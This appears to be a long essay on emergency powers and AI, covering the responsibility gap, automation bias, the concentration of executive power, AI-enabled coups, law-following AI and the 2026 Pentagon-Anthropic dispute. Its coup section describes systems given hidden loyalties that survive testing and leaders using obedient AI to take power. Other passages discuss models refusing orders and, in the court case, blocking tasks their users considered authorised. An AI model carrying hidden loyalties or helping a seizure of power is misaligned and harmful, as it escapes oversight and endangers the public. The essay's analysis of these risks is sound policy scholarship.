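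Automating emergency decisions weakens Locke's theory the least. People can turn against a government that uses bad software, just as they can against one that uses bad policemen. But they have to judge whether the ruler has betrayed their trust, which is harder when a minister who used the emergency to lock up her opponents could blame a malfunction.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias gave the problem its name in 2004. The argument in Matthias's *The responsibility gap* runs roughly as follows:

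1. We can fairly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. The manufacturer and operator of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict its behaviour.
3. So neither of them is morally responsible for what it does.
4. Society must therefore give up such machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

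Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to autonomous weapons and considers three candidates for responsibility. He argues that the designers built the weapon to choose for itself, so its choices are not theirs. The commanding officer ordered its use, but Sparrow says that blaming her would sometimes mean blaming her for actions she had no control over. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls this passage the classic statement of the argument. Sparrow also rejects the machine as a candidate, because nobody can punish it. He adds that a just war requires someone who can justly answer for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

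The argument does not apply to a floodgate that closes at a fixed water level, because whoever set the level could predict when the gate would close. Even with learning systems, people can often predict how many errors there will be, though not which ones. If tests show that one name in 50 is wrong, the minister should expect about eight innocent people on a list of 400. She cannot know that the nurse will be one of them, but we blame a builder who leaves a pit uncovered even though he does not know who will fall into it.

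This answer depends on tests that resemble the real emergency. If the error rate turns out to be one in five in a new kind of uprising, the minister is at fault for relying on software in conditions where nobody had tested it. A responsibility gap remains only when people tested a system carefully, used it as intended and still could not have foreseen how it would fail. That will sometimes happen, but much less often than Matthias's second premise suggests.

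### Finding people to hold responsible

Philosophers still disagree about whether autonomous AI creates a responsibility gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) denies that it does, while *The Start Button Problem* (2025) reports that no solution to the moral problem has won enough agreement to settle it.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap a mirage, arguing that AI systems cannot bear responsibility, so people bear all of it. It holds designers responsible for how the system works, deployers for where they use it, and operators for checking its output. But the software's lack of responsibility does not prove that a person is responsible, since there may be nobody to blame, as after an earthquake. To hold these people responsible, one must also show that they failed to do something they should have done.

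*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the opposite concern, that responsibility for autonomous agents may be spread too thinly to matter. It recommends developing ways to hold accountable either the AI itself or an associated entity such as its owner. In the nurse's case the owner is the ministry, so holding the owner accountable would return responsibility to the officials who chose the software.

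Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, accepts that sometimes nobody is at fault for a harm, but argues that someone is still responsible. In his example, a lorry driver runs over and kills a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an explanation and an assurance that he took care. Kiener argues that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did everything the duty required. When an AI system causes harm, many engineers, testers, regulators and users may meet both conditions, so he finds an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap.

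This would give the nurse a right to an explanation from the minister, the police and the developers. But a person who took proper care can give her one without facing a penalty, and when a dozen people owe her an explanation, each can blame the others. Few ministers would hesitate because they feared having to explain themselves.

The dispute has lasted partly because "responsibility" covers several things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish gaps in culpability (who deserves blame), moral and public accountability (both about who can explain what happened), and active responsibility (whether people recognise and carry out their duty to prevent harm). Kiener mostly addresses the need for explanation. A government can do most about active responsibility, by deciding before an emergency who must test the software, who may suspend it and who will answer for it in parliament.

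AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with other software, make these duties harder to define. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) uses the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks an agent to do and what it does. If a minister tells an agent to find insurgents, it may search hospital payrolls without being asked to. She is still responsible for giving it access to those records.

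### Command responsibility and accepting blame in advance

Under the doctrine of command responsibility in international criminal law, military commanders are liable for crimes by subordinates under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues against Sparrow that the chain of command can also be used to determine who is responsible for what autonomous weapons do.

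Command responsibility does not fit software exactly, because it presupposes that a subordinate committed a crime, and software has no criminal intent. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) finds a growing "accountability chasm" in the use of decision-support systems such as Lavender and Gospel during the Gaza conflict. Scharf and Bazzy want judges to adapt command responsibility and accessory liability, which covers people who help others commit crimes. They prefer this to strict liability, under which a commander could be liable without being at fault.

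If courts applied a similar standard to the minister, they would ask what she should have known. She would have a good defence if a well-tested system failed in a way nobody had seen before, but a much weaker one if it failed that way again, or if she had ignored complaints from people the police had wrongly detained.

Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, objects that soldiers make mistakes too, and that an honest mistake is usually not a crime. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) argues that there is still an accountability gap, because the people around an autonomous weapon may have little or no control over its choice of target. Heller is right that mistakes went unpunished before machines made them. But an investigator can ask a soldier what she saw, and may find that her mistake was not honest.

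Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does, as a condition of holding a prestigious office. Ministers already do something similar when they resign over departmental failures they did not cause. The proposal partly answers Sparrow's complaint about fairness, because the minister agreed to bear the risk. It also gives her a reason to have the software tested. It is a weaker answer to Walzer, because agreeing to accept the penalty for a wrong does not make her guilty of it.

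Sienknecht's *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* proposes an AI oversight body for decisions on the use of force, so that individuals can take responsibility for what the system decides. But the people a government chooses to take the blame may have no power to change anything. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone, which, as AIhub explains, absorbs blame when automation fails, much as part of a car absorbs the energy of a crash. Whoever accepts responsibility in advance should therefore be able to reject the system before anyone uses it and to stop it afterwards.

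### Logs as evidence

Software can record what it does more reliably than people remember what they did. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Several crew members remembered the aircraft descending, but the ship's recorded data showed it had been climbing.

Investigators could use the ministry's log to find out which records the software read, how it scored the nurse and who approved the list. If the ministry had kept the same version of the software, they could also run it again with one of her journeys removed from the data and see whether she was still listed. They cannot do this with a police officer's suspicion. But the test would only show what had raised her score, and the court would still have to decide whether that was a good reason to detain her.

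Sarah Logan, a contributor to Erskine and Miller's special issue, argues that the rules of evidence in international criminal law provide a way to assign accountability without complete certainty or complete records. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted DNA evidence and satellite images, though its judges were not experts in either. Other evidence could support or contradict this material, and the defence could challenge it. The nurse cannot challenge a log that the government keeps secret, or check it against other evidence.

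### The double black box

*The Double Black Box* (Deeks, 2025) examines governments' use of opaque AI systems in national security work that is itself secret. The secrecy and the opacity each make the other harder to overcome. A legislator with clearance to read the file may find only a score, and an independent expert who could investigate that score may lack clearance.

*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, Patel's (2025) review of the book, describes how this affects oversight. Government lawyers may be unable to trace the data used to train a system, especially if a private contractor trained it. Members of Congress may not know why a weapon failed, how much autonomy it had or whether an agency used AI to write an important intelligence report, so they may not know which incidents to investigate.

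This is a serious problem for ratification after the fact, because the public cannot judge an unlawful act without an open account of what officials did and why. In Captain Little's case, the Supreme Court could compare the president's order with the statute and see where they differed. In the nurse's case, secrecy may hide the list, and even a minister who wants to confess may be unable to say why the nurse was on it. Parliament might approve the detentions because the attacks stopped, without knowing whether the detentions helped stop them.

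A dishonest minister can also hide abuse by saying that the software is too complicated to explain and too secret to show. The public then cannot tell whether journalists are on its list by mistake or because someone deliberately added them.

Deeks proposes a statute to restrict high-risk national security AI and require reports to Congress, like those it receives on covert action. Some decisions would also require a notification similar to the one in the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law on sending American forces into hostilities. Patel thinks this would be an improvement but points out that both kinds of reporting are designed for separate, identifiable actions, whereas an AI system may run in the background all the time. Congress would have to decide which uses require a notification. For emergencies, it could start with any use that leads to detention, force or the seizure of property.

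Patel also suggests publishing more about these systems. Congress has required the government to review important opinions of the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for release. Even with passages removed, these opinions have helped the public understand some surveillance programmes and judge whether they are legal. A similar review could support ratification if it were quick, since a partial account published while the minister is still in office is more useful than a full one thirty years later.

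### When human approval is real

Governments often promise that a person will make the final decision. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Patel notes that the directive does not explain what levels are appropriate, or who would be accountable if a system caused damage that violated the laws of war.

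Approval is a safeguard only if the person giving it might refuse, and automation bias makes refusal less likely. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight while doing other tasks. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right. When it failed to alert them to an event, they responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without the aid. Students with the aid also followed some of its wrong recommendations, although reliable gauges contradicted them.

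This experiment tested students with divided attention, not ministers on a short deadline, so we cannot use its figures to estimate how often a minister would miss an error. They do show that people may check less carefully when a computer helps them. A government therefore cannot assume that an official who catches 97 percent of problems alone will catch the same share of a computer's mistakes.

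Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military identification task in which they received advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. A short briefing on AI could therefore make a minister more trusting without making her better at finding errors.

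Intelligence officers told the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham in 2024 that they had often spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked as a target, mostly to confirm the target was a man. They said they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli military disputed his account and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. But rejecting what a computer shows can be just as dangerous. The crew of the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner even though the ship had correct data on its altitude.

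The minister has ten minutes to approve 400 names, or one and a half seconds for each, so her approval is nominal. She has no time to find out that the nurse works at three hospitals. If a proper check takes 15 minutes per name, 50 officials could check the whole list in two hours. The police could begin with the people whose files the officials had already checked.

A high approval rate does not show that the checks are nominal, since officials should approve most of what a good system recommends. The ministry could test its officials by adding a few invented people whose files clearly show they are innocent, and removing them before the list reaches the police. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. If the officials approve most of the invented names, their review offers the nurse little protection.

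The ministry should also record the errors its officials correct. AIhub points out that people working with automated systems quietly prevent many failures, and the AI then gets the credit. A ministry that overlooked this work might dismiss the officials because the software seemed reliable.

When nobody has time to check an automated decision properly, as in the scenario of an attack on the electricity grid, the government should admit that it has delegated the decision in advance. The minister who authorised the system should answer for what it does, not the duty officer who had a few seconds to press a button.

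## How AI could change the balance between the executive and its checks

A duty officer with enough time and information can refuse to carry out an order. Theories of emergency power seldom discuss such refusals, but most describe powers that a leader can use only if other people cooperate. Rossiter's constitutional dictator needs soldiers to hold a city and officials to publish his decrees, and Schmitt's sovereign can suspend the law only if other people act on his decision. Any of these people can delay an order, ask for it in writing, tell a journalist or refuse. Soldiers' reluctance helped to defeat martial law in South Korea in 2024. If automated systems did the work of these soldiers and officials, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate, and a check on his power would weaken without any change to the constitution.

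### Rozenshtein's five mechanisms

In the lecture with the electricity grid scenario, Rozenshtein describes five ways AI could concentrate power in the American presidency. Four would extend what a president can do, and the fifth would give the president closer control over the officials who carry it out.

He begins with emergency powers, which in his view have been restrained mainly because emergencies were rare and came to an end. AI could keep the country under constant threat, because it helps attackers find weaknesses faster than defenders can repair them. In one example, a foreign power attacks water or financial systems, and within hours the president invokes several emergency authorities. Software begins monitoring all network traffic and screening financial transactions. The crisis may pass in 48 hours, but the monitoring stays in place for the next one.

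Rozenshtein probably overstates how well this restraint worked before AI, since presidents already routinely renewed old emergencies. Courts also sometimes defer less than he suggests. A few months after the lecture, the Supreme Court rejected the emergency tariffs he had given as an example. But importers knew they were paying a tariff and could sue, while people may never learn that software has screened their bank transfers.

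The second mechanism is complete enforcement of the law. Congress wrote harsh penalties on the assumption that prosecutors would ignore most minor offences. If software identified every person who had overstayed a visa and issued an order for each, immigration officers would carry out millions of orders that nobody had considered individually. Rozenshtein concedes that this might be more accurate and consistent than human enforcement, but it would also punish far more people than Congress intended.

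Third, a president could use AI to flood the public with personalised messages during a scandal, telling one voter that a congressional investigation threatens police funding and her neighbour something else. This would make ratification after the fact much less reliable. The First Amendment's protection of free speech does not limit what the government itself says. The fourth mechanism is the combination of secrecy and opacity that Deeks calls the double black box.

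The fifth concerns the nearly three million people who work for the executive branch. Truman predicted that Eisenhower, who was used to the army, would give orders as president and find that nothing happened. Rozenshtein thinks AI could change that. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration office, used Meta's Llama 2 model to classify federal employees' replies to an email that offered them resignation terms. Similar software could search all their messages for dissent. A model trained on the president's speeches and orders could also check every memo and draft regulation against his likely views, even on subjects he never considered.

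Some American lawyers hold the unitary executive theory, which says the constitution requires the president to control everything the executive branch does. Rozenshtein replies that bureaucratic delay, professional independence and expert dissent may be protecting the country from tyranny. But they can also frustrate an elected government's lawful policies and slow urgent work, such as evacuating a flooded town. His argument is much stronger when officials question whether an order is legal than when they simply dislike the policy.

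### From an obedient workforce to a coup

Even dictators now rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can desert them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that a leader with AI systems loyal only to him could replace these people and then use the systems to seize power unlawfully. Strikes would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' jobs, and the leader could eventually dispense with his allies too.

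The paper describes how this might happen even if nobody plans a coup at first. During a confrontation with a rival power, an army rushes to buy robots to replace soldiers. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but don't specify which takes priority, so in some situations the robots will carry out the head of state's illegal orders.

Forethought also warns that developers might give a system a hidden loyalty that survives the army's tests, and that a few company executives or officials might keep the most capable systems for themselves. In either case, the public and most of the government might not know there was anything to resist.

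### How much refusal has restrained governments

Officials who are able to refuse an unlawful ruler's orders can also refuse to defend a lawful government. Both happened in Germany in March 1920, when Wolfgang Kapp and a force of rebel troops seized Berlin. Hans von Seeckt, a senior general, had refused to send troops against them, and the elected government fled. Civil servants then refused to carry out Kapp's orders, a general strike stopped the city, and he gave up within days.

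In other emergencies hardly anyone refused orders. German officials mostly carried out the decree of February 1933, and American soldiers removed Japanese Americans from the Pacific coast as ordered. People in Berlin in 1920 could follow the elected government instead, and people in Seoul in 2024 could follow the National Assembly. Refusal seems to work best when people know whom else to obey. A plotter does not need everybody's obedience, however. Forethought notes that some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters stopped other forces from intervening.

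Automation could weaken this check long before it replaced everyone. Rozenshtein reports that 20 people using AI in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing video, now do what once took 2,000. Suppose each analyst independently has a 2 percent chance of refusing an unlawful order. With 2,000 analysts, we would expect about 40 refusals, and at least one would be practically certain. With 20, the chance of at least one is about a third (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). Real refusals are not independent, since one person's example encourages others. A leader can also pick 20 loyal people much more easily than 2,000.

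Rozenshtein says that the tools he describes already exist or will within a few years, whereas Forethought wrote in April 2025 that the dangers it described required AI far beyond what then existed. They are mostly discussing different work, since Rozenshtein's systems read, sort and recommend, while Forethought's can replace a soldier. About 500 American government organisations were using Anthropic's Claude by October 2026, according to company figures. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* cautions that nobody has independently verified those figures. One state government team reportedly used Claude to respond to a ransomware attack in eight minutes instead of two or three days.

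In these examples, systems speed up officials' work but do not replace the officials. Governments still need people to clear a street or guard a prisoner, so refusal is likely to become rarer first in the offices that decide whom to watch or detain. Even that would be serious, because the police officer at the nurse's door can object only if she knows something is wrong with the list.

### Systems that refuse unlawful orders

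Developers could instead build systems that refuse illegal orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing AI agents to obey the law even when the people they work for want them to break it, and they consider this especially important for agents that do government work. The threat of a court martial or a lost pension can deter a soldier or official from refusing, but it would not deter such a system, and every copy of the system would refuse.

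Uniform behaviour is also a weakness, because an argument that persuades one copy of the system may persuade every copy, whereas a leader would have to win over soldiers separately. The leader could also order a new version without the refusals. Forethought therefore recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers, that independent groups test for hidden loyalties, and that no one person direct enough military systems to stage a coup. It admits that a powerful leader might remove many of these protections while seizing power.

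Some developers have published rules of this kind. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document used in training, says that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed many people's help. It tells Claude to refuse such help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if Anthropic asks for it. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, remains subject to real checks and acts openly. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rule out using the company's models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic processes.

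Companies can rewrite such rules, and training does not guarantee that a model will follow them. Anthropic also acknowledges that its document does not fully fit some of its specialised models. A company also cannot enforce its rules on a model that anyone can download. Rozenshtein points out that Meta could not have stopped the government from using Llama to sort its employees' emails.

An AI system that only follows the law would have helped Hitler once the Reichstag had passed the Enabling Act in March 1933. One that judges legitimacy might have refused, but it might also refuse a lawful order from an elected government because its developer had a mistaken idea of legitimacy.

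### Locke's question for a machine

Locke argued that rulers need prerogative because strict obedience to the law sometimes destroys what the law is meant to protect. An AI system that never breaks the law would seem to fail in those cases.

The law's own exceptions remove part of this problem. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), California's Supreme Court held that San Francisco's chief official did not have to pay for a house he had ordered blown up to stop a fire. Under that ruling, an AI system could have helped him choose the house without breaking the law.

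The police chief below the broken dam is harder to help. Suppose she unlawfully orders an automated rescue vehicle to break down a family's door and take them away. If the vehicle refuses, the family may drown. If its designers let it decide when a danger justifies breaking the law, they have given it prerogative.

The designers could instead let the chief override the refusal in her own name and have the system automatically report the override to a court or the legislature. She would then have to answer for the decision. The report would also provide the admission that Gross's model requires and that officials have rarely been willing to make.

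President Yoon would also have welcomed an override. Some orders should therefore have no override, above all those that would prevent other people from judging the official afterwards, such as closing the legislature, arresting judges or cancelling an election. The chief can break down a door without removing anyone who could judge her. An absolute rule will occasionally be wrong. If the parliament building were about to flood, for example, people might have to clear it themselves.

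Someone must also decide what the law requires when officials disagree. In 1861 Chief Justice Taney ruled that Lincoln could not suspend habeas corpus, but Lincoln thought he could. An AI system guarding the prisoner in that case, John Merryman, would have released him if its designers had told it to follow the courts, and kept him if they had told it to obey the president unless an order was plainly illegal. Rozenshtein notes that nobody has yet worked out how to teach a model what following the law means. Developers now largely settle such questions, but a legislature could settle the most important ones by statute for any system a government uses to detain people or use force.

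### When AI is the emergency

An AI system may also cause the emergency. *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (Frazier, 2024) focuses on American state legislatures, while most discussion of states in a crisis concerns governors. Thirty-five state constitutions contain some version of a "continuity of government" clause that the federal government drafted during the Cold War. Legislatures have rarely invoked these clauses, so courts have not settled what triggers them or what powers they give.

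Wisconsin's clause, for example, covers emergencies resulting from "enemy action in the form of an attack". If software shut down the state's hospitals and power stations, it might be weeks before anyone knew whether a foreign government, a criminal gang or a malfunction was responsible. A narrow reading of the clause could leave the legislature without the power when it needed it, while a broad one could allow any large computer failure to be treated as an enemy attack.

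Frazier wants scholars to interpret the clauses, and states to amend them, before a disaster. He argues that many governors lost legal and popular support for sweeping action during COVID-19, while many legislatures gained authority. Relying on legislatures would at least keep some emergency decisions with a body whose members can disagree. This would not help if legislators could not meet or communicate, so states also need to plan beforehand how they would do so in an emergency.

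### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the American government threatened to use a wartime production law against the AI developer Anthropic, then blacklisted it under other laws. Anthropic had supplied defence and intelligence agencies since 2024, and its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the defence department used its model, so it could not block a prohibited use the way a soldier can refuse an order.

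In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI would make possible in surveillance. The dispute was therefore about uses that might be legal, which makes the company's position harder to defend than a refusal to break the law.

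On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act. Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026) explains that the Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president compel companies to accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence. Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) argues that the Act's reach depends on what the government demands, and that its ambiguities help both sides. Using the Act to give the army priority for an existing product is much more familiar than using it to make a company remove its restrictions. Rozenshtein later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

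Anthropic refused, and Hegseth chose to blacklist the company. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The department then issued formal designations under two statutes, which led to separate lawsuits.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it fair process beforehand. She also found that the company did not meet the first statute's definition of a supply chain risk. The government's two threats contradicted each other, because using the Defense Production Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the blacklist treated it as a danger. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier.

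The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the second statute, which allows a shortened procedure for urgent national security needs. In April it called the question of what counts as urgent "novel and difficult" but declined to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against the risk of a court managing how the department obtained vital AI "during an active military conflict".

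On 25 September the court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority found the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would design Claude to block tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. The majority held that the law depends on what the company does, "not why", though they did not doubt its good intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying that the statute does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

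The government has a serious argument, because commanders need to know that their equipment will work, and voters did not elect a software company to decide how the army fights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department makes military decisions. But the majority's reasoning could also apply to a developer that trains a model to refuse unlawful orders, if the department disagreed about which orders were unlawful. Developers might then lose military customers for building in the refusals that Forethought recommends.

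In this case one official, the defence secretary, decided both that the matter was urgent and how to respond, which Rossiter's second criterion was meant to prevent. Anthropic complains in its request for a rehearing that the majority excused the missing procedure because following it would not have changed his decision, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. If the majority did reason this way, the procedure protects a company least when the official has already made up his mind.

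Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably hear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The California ruling against the other designation remained in effect after the September decision.

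Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026) quotes a letter urging Congress to investigate, which argued that Americans should not have to rely on a private company as the last defence of their rights. Members of Congress have since proposed statutory limits. According to MeriTalk, Elissa Slotkin's bill would ban the Pentagon from using AI to authorise nuclear launches or carry out mass surveillance, and would require a human to explicitly authorise lethal drone strikes. Adam Schiff's bill would require a designated human commander to keep final authority over any use of force involving autonomous weapons, so at least one person could still refuse.
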